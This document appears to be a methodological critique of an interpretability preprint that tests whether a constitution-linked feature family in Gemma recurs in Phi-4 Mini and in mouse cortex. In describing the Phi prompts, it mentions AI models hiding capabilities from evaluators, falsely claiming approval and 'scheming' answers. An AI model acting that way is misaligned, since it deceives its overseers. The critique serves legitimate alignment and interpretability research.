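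The first four rows are the same for every claim because redistribution and exact identity both require the family to recur. A group is stable if it reappears when researchers repeat the training or refit the dictionary on the original model. Fixing the group in advance matters because a researcher who can adjust it after seeing the target will usually find something that fits.

Nearby controls are groups of features that resemble the family without belonging to it, such as features for violence when the family concerns refusal. Random directions are a weaker control, because activations vary little along most of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies subspaces that distinguish translations of the same problem. It adds a control subspace, learned without language labels, made from the directions along which the activations vary most. If that subspace gives the same result, the result isn't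 specific to language.

To check relations among members, a researcher can compute the cosine between every pair of members within each model and correlate the two lists. This needs no alignment map, because each cosine uses only one model's coordinates. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) applies a similar idea to whole embedding spaces, describing each item by its similarity to a set of reference items. To estimate the chance level, the researcher can shuffle the member labels in one model and recompute the correlation. A family of six has 720 possible orderings, but a family of three has only six, so even a perfect result for three members would occur by chance at least one time in six.

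Redistribution also requires more than a change of coordinates. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) compares two copies of a Pythia model trained from different seeds and reports that one subspace had the same geometry in both but a different direction. Such copies have unrelated coordinates, so the difference in direction alone would not count as redistribution.

### What ATLAS measures

*ATLAS*, an April 2026 preprint by a team at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), is a good case for the table because it claims family-level correspondence with redistribution and explicitly denies exact identity. Its basic unit is a "chart", a small group of directions at one layer and in one part of the model's answer, and the distribution of activations along them. It compares the directions with chart measures and the distributions with occupancy measures.

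| Measure | Type | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Angles between the two sets of axes | Chart | Mean at most 35°, largest at most 70° |
| Angles between subspaces fitted to the activations | Chart | Mean at most 35°, largest at most 70° |
| Squared Wasserstein distance, normalised | Occupancy | At most 0.55 |
| Energy distance, normalised | Occupancy | At most 0.65 |

The subspaces have at most six dimensions. The energy distance between two distributions is 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖, where X and X′ are random points from one distribution and Y and Y′ are from the other. This distance is zero only if the distributions are equal. Seneque and colleagues also record the shift in the mean but set no threshold for it.

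In these terms, the study's exact identity means passing both kinds of test, and its redistribution means failing only on occupancy.

### The source family in Gemma

The family comes from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, which the team trained on a "constitution", a list of written principles. Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *ENIGMA*. They took the desired principles from the ABC's editorial policies and had a language model generate opposing ones. During training, Gemma writes several answers to each question, and the training reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer scores for having the right tags around the reasoning and the answer, and gets a small bonus if it is more likely under its own principle than under others. Whether it is correct doesn't affect the score. A penalty limits how far the model's activations drift. All the learned changes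 are in an adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers can switch off.

*ATLAS* subtracted the activations with the adapter off from those with it on, for the same tokens, and chose a chart in the reasoning part of the answers. The chart appeared in 310 of 320 reviewed answers and in all 84 answers whose behavioural score had flipped. If the 84 are among the 320, the chart also appeared in 226 of the other 236 answers (96%), so its presence barely distinguishes flipped answers from the rest. The flipped answers moved slightly further on the chart, by 0.0385 on a measure of distance between subspaces.

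A patching test then checked whether the compact chart is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching the chart changed the score by −0.0571 compared with no edit. Patching everything perpendicular to it had exactly the same effect, and a random patch had none. Seneque and colleagues accept that the chart failed this test, so they carried over a broader family of related subspaces around it instead of the chart alone. That choice fits the result, but a broader family also has more ways to match something in another model.

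The family's stability in Gemma is also uncertain. It had 11 units under the study's criteria. In training variants that used the same constitution, only 6 were recoverable, and the family's core moved from the reasoning and the answer to the answer alone. The preprint reports no repeat of the main training with a different random seed, so the family has no same-model baseline.

### The search in Phi

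The target was Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini. The team left the model unchanged and put a constitution in its prompt instead of training an adapter. The prompts were requests to do things like delete fraud alerts, postpone elections, hide capabilities from evaluators or falsely claim approval.

The team searched only six places in Phi, covering three layers (23 to 25) in each of two parts of the reasoning. They chose one using 64 answers reserved for the purpose, prioritising geometric fit over behavioural separation. With the choice fixed, they compared 32 new answers written under the informative constitution with 32 written under a "null-random" control constitution. The table shows how well the score along the selected directions separated the two conditions. It also includes the later tests on multiple-choice questions and mice, with 95% intervals where the preprint gives them.

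| Test | AUC | Mean gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Main test in Phi | 0.984 (0.952 to 1.000) | 5.50 (4.87 to 6.17) |
| Highest values among 21 controls | 0.669 | 1.17 |
| Second test in Phi, on honesty and deception | 0.622 (0.441 to 0.785) | 1.13 (−1.26 to 3.29) |
| Multiple choice, reasoning | 0.434 | −0.49 |
| Multiple choice, answer | 0.452 | −0.34 |
| Mouse cortex, average of five mice | 0.72 | 4.50 (1.99 to 8.22) |

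The main test passed the chart thresholds but failed on occupancy, so Seneque and colleagues classify the result as redistribution. The second test used the same place in Phi but didn't beat the strongest controls, and its interval includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. In that test, 30 of the model's 32 answers were acceptable under the informative constitution and 22 of 32 under the control, but the internal score hardly reflected this difference.

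The multiple-choice tests, which compared 256 answers per condition, failed: the AUC was below 0.5, so the score tended to rank answers in the wrong order. In a follow-up on the full activations, 110 of 192 answers under the informative constitution fell within the region defined on Gemma, compared with none of 192 under the control. Seneque and colleagues declined to count this nearby signal as redistribution.

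Both multiple-choice tests nevertheless passed the chart thresholds and failed on occupancy, as the main test did, so the geometry didn't distinguish the success from the failures. The angle criterion also seems easy to meet, because in the follow-up it accounted for only 6 rejections, while distance from the centre of the Gemma region accounted for 268. The angles can fail, as they did in one subset of the multiple-choice answers, but most of the evidence for correspondence has to come from the behavioural comparison.

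### Five mice

The last test used recordings from the frontal cortex of mice, made while experimenters used light to silence parts of the brain. The team fixed the Gemma family and the scoring rules, then tested each mouse with the scoring fitted to the other four. The gap was positive in all five mice, which would happen by chance one time in 32. However, the AUC was only 0.543 and 0.568 in two mice, and 1.000 in another. Without the mouse that scored 1.000, the average AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.65.

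Four of the five mice passed both the chart and the occupancy thresholds. Under the study's own definitions, that would be exact identity between Gemma and each of those mice, but Seneque and colleagues label all five results redistribution. If a mouse's cortex can pass, passing can't be strong evidence that two families are identical. In a supporting analysis, the null-random and informative constitutions each had an average AUC of 0.85 in mice, so the mouse results give little reason to think that the match is specific to the informative constitution.

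### Safeguards and stated limits

The study's procedure is stricter than much of the work on feature correspondence. The team fixed the Gemma family before scoring Phi or the mice, declared the six candidates in advance, and used separate answers to choose among them. They recorded every manual label. For the mice, they reported the part of the recording that best fitted their structural criteria, although another part had a higher AUC (0.82). They also published the failed tests and used them to limit the claim. Further results on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and other mouse data count only as supporting evidence.

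Seneque and colleagues say they have not shown that the family is identical across systems, that it causes the behaviour in Phi, that the compact chart is sufficient in Gemma, or that anyone could use the family as a monitor. They describe the family's link to Phi's behaviour as weak.

The six-candidate search is not a serious problem. With 32 answers per condition, the AUC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Even if the team had used the test answers to pick the best of six useless scores, the best AUC would have averaged about 0.59, far below 0.984.

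The same calculation shows that the controls were weak. The best of 21 independent scores with no information about the condition would average about 0.64, close to the best control's 0.669. Most of the control directions probably carried almost no information about the condition, so any direction that responded to the prompt could have beaten them.

This also appears not to be the team's first look at the data, since the preprint describes a corrected rerun that changed the selected place in Phi. The preprint seems to mix the two versions. The main text gives layer 24 and the reasoning span, but an appendix table gives layer 23 and the late-reasoning span. The average scores of +1.47 and −2.06 differ by 3.53, not the reported 5.50. Readers can't tell which numbers belong together, although these discrepancies don't show that the main result is wrong.

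### The constitution in Phi's prompt

The biggest problem with the main test is that Phi's input text differs between the two conditions, so its activations would differ even if its answers didn't. The Gemma family might represent the wording or topic of the constitution, and another language model given the same text could well represent it in a similar way. That would be a real correspondence, but not evidence that Phi has the structure behind a change in behaviour.

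The team's own audit suggests that the score tracks the prompt more closely than the behaviour. The audit rated 43 of 48 answers acceptable under the informative constitution and 32 of 48 under the control. A perfect detector of acceptable answers would separate the two groups with an AUC of only 0.61, because most answers in both are acceptable. An AUC of 0.984 must therefore come largely from some other difference between the conditions.

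Two other results point to the same conclusion. Changing the prompts changed the structural labels of 28–34% of answers but the behavioural scores of only 3–6%. In another check related to the multiple-choice tests, removing the constitution from Phi's prompt eliminated the separation.

It is also unclear what behaviour the family is supposed to have in common. In Gemma, the informative constitution more often led to coherent harmful answers, such as support for a governor who wanted to delay elections. In Phi, it more often led to honest answers. Seneque and colleagues interpret both results as the model settling on one course of action instead of giving a confused or contradictory answer. This could be right, and a family's role can change under redistribution. But if harmful and honest answers both count as the expected behaviour, the prediction is hard to refute unless the team measures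 coherence directly.

### One reviewer who knew the conditions

A single reviewer decided whether each of Phi's answers was acceptable. The reviewer could see which constitution was in the prompt and the result of an automatic rule, but not the internal scores used to choose the place in Phi. Hiding the scores lowers the risk that the reviewer adjusted labels to fit the geometry, but the reviewer could still have judged answers more kindly under the informative constitution.

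Manual review was reasonable, because Phi sometimes labelled an honest answer "scheming" or a dishonest one "aligned", and the automatic rule then misclassified it. But the reviewer changed the labels on 41 of the 64 answers in the main test, so the behavioural result depends heavily on one person's judgement. We can't estimate how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

The 32 answers per condition aren't independent either. The test half of the question set has only 16 distinct questions, and each also appears as a paraphrase and as a matched control. If the published interval treats every answer as a separate observation, it is too narrow.

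### The dimension behind the angles

How strongly a mean angle of 35° supports correspondence depends on the dimension of the space. Gemma and Phi have different widths, so the angles between their families must have been measured in a common space, but the preprint doesn't give its dimension. For the main test, it reports an overall structural score of 0.56 and that the angles passed, but it doesn't give the angles.

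A mean angle of 35° would be overwhelming evidence of a match at Phi's full width, but it could be worthless in a small space. Two random planes in three dimensions always share a line, so one of their two angles is zero. They pass both thresholds whenever the other angle is at most 70°, which happens 66% of the time.

Between these extremes is the case where each subspace has half the dimensions of the space. In *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, Aubrun (2021) proves that the angles between two such random subspaces spread evenly from 0° to 90° when the space is large. Two six-dimensional families in a 12-dimensional space should come close to this, with a mean of about 45°. Such families would rarely pass the thresholds by chance, but a mean of 35° would be much weaker evidence than at full width. Without the dimension of the space, readers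 can't tell which case applies, so the chart result doesn't yet meet the table's requirement of a match above chance.

Small angles also don't show that relations among the members carried over, and the preprint doesn't compare individual members.

### What the occupancy failure compares

A claim of redistribution from Gemma to Phi needs a measured difference between the two models. The preprint's detailed occupancy figures instead compare the informative constitution with the control at the same place in Phi. For the reasoning part of the answers, the normalised Wasserstein distance was 1.72–1.78 and the energy distance was 1.43–1.46, both well above their thresholds. Wasserstein distances between neighbouring layers were 0.02–0.08, so the measure can detect a close match.

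A strong behavioural result almost guarantees that this test will fail. If the scores in each condition follow a bell curve with equal spread, an AUC of 0.984 means that the averages are about three standard deviations apart. In a six-dimensional family with equal variance in every direction, that shift alone gives a squared Wasserstein distance of about 9.2, or 1.5 times the total variance. If the study normalises by total variance, a result this strong cannot meet the threshold of 0.55.

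The same difference between conditions would then count twice, as evidence that the family recurs and as evidence that it has been redistributed. It is unclear from the preprint whether the overall occupancy verdict is based on this comparison or on a separate one between Gemma and Phi. Until that is settled, it is safer to say that exact identity remains unproven than that Seneque and colleagues have measured a change of role or position between the two models.

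### What a replication should add

A replication could start by training several Gemma adapters on the same constitution from different random seeds, to provide the missing same-model baseline, and others on unrelated constitutions, as nearby controls. Both sets should go through the same search in Phi. If the unrelated families fit Phi equally well, the original match isn't specific.

Judging the angle test requires the dimension of the common space, the measured angles, and how often random subspaces pass when put through the whole procedure. A subspace made from Phi's directions of greatest variance, like the control in *Beyond Accuracy*, would be a stricter control than a random one. The occupancy test should compare Gemma with Phi on the same questions and under the same constitution, using an alignment map fitted to other text.

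The control text should match the constitution in length, style and topic, to separate the effect of the prompt from the behaviour. A simpler check, which needs no new experiment, is to test whether the internal score still distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable answers written under the same constitution. If it doesn't, the family may reflect the text Phi was given more than how Phi will behave. At least two reviewers who don't know the conditions should label the answers, and the error estimates should resample whole questions instead of single answers.

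Causal evidence is still missing, because the interventions so far had almost no effect. One that covered several related subspaces improved results by 0.04 because of a single answer, and regenerating answers in a matched comparison improved 6, worsened 7 and left 11 unchanged. A replication should add and remove the family in Phi at several strengths, with controls of equal size and a check for side effects. If removing the family makes Phi less honest under the constitution and the controls do not, that would be direct evidence that Phi uses it.
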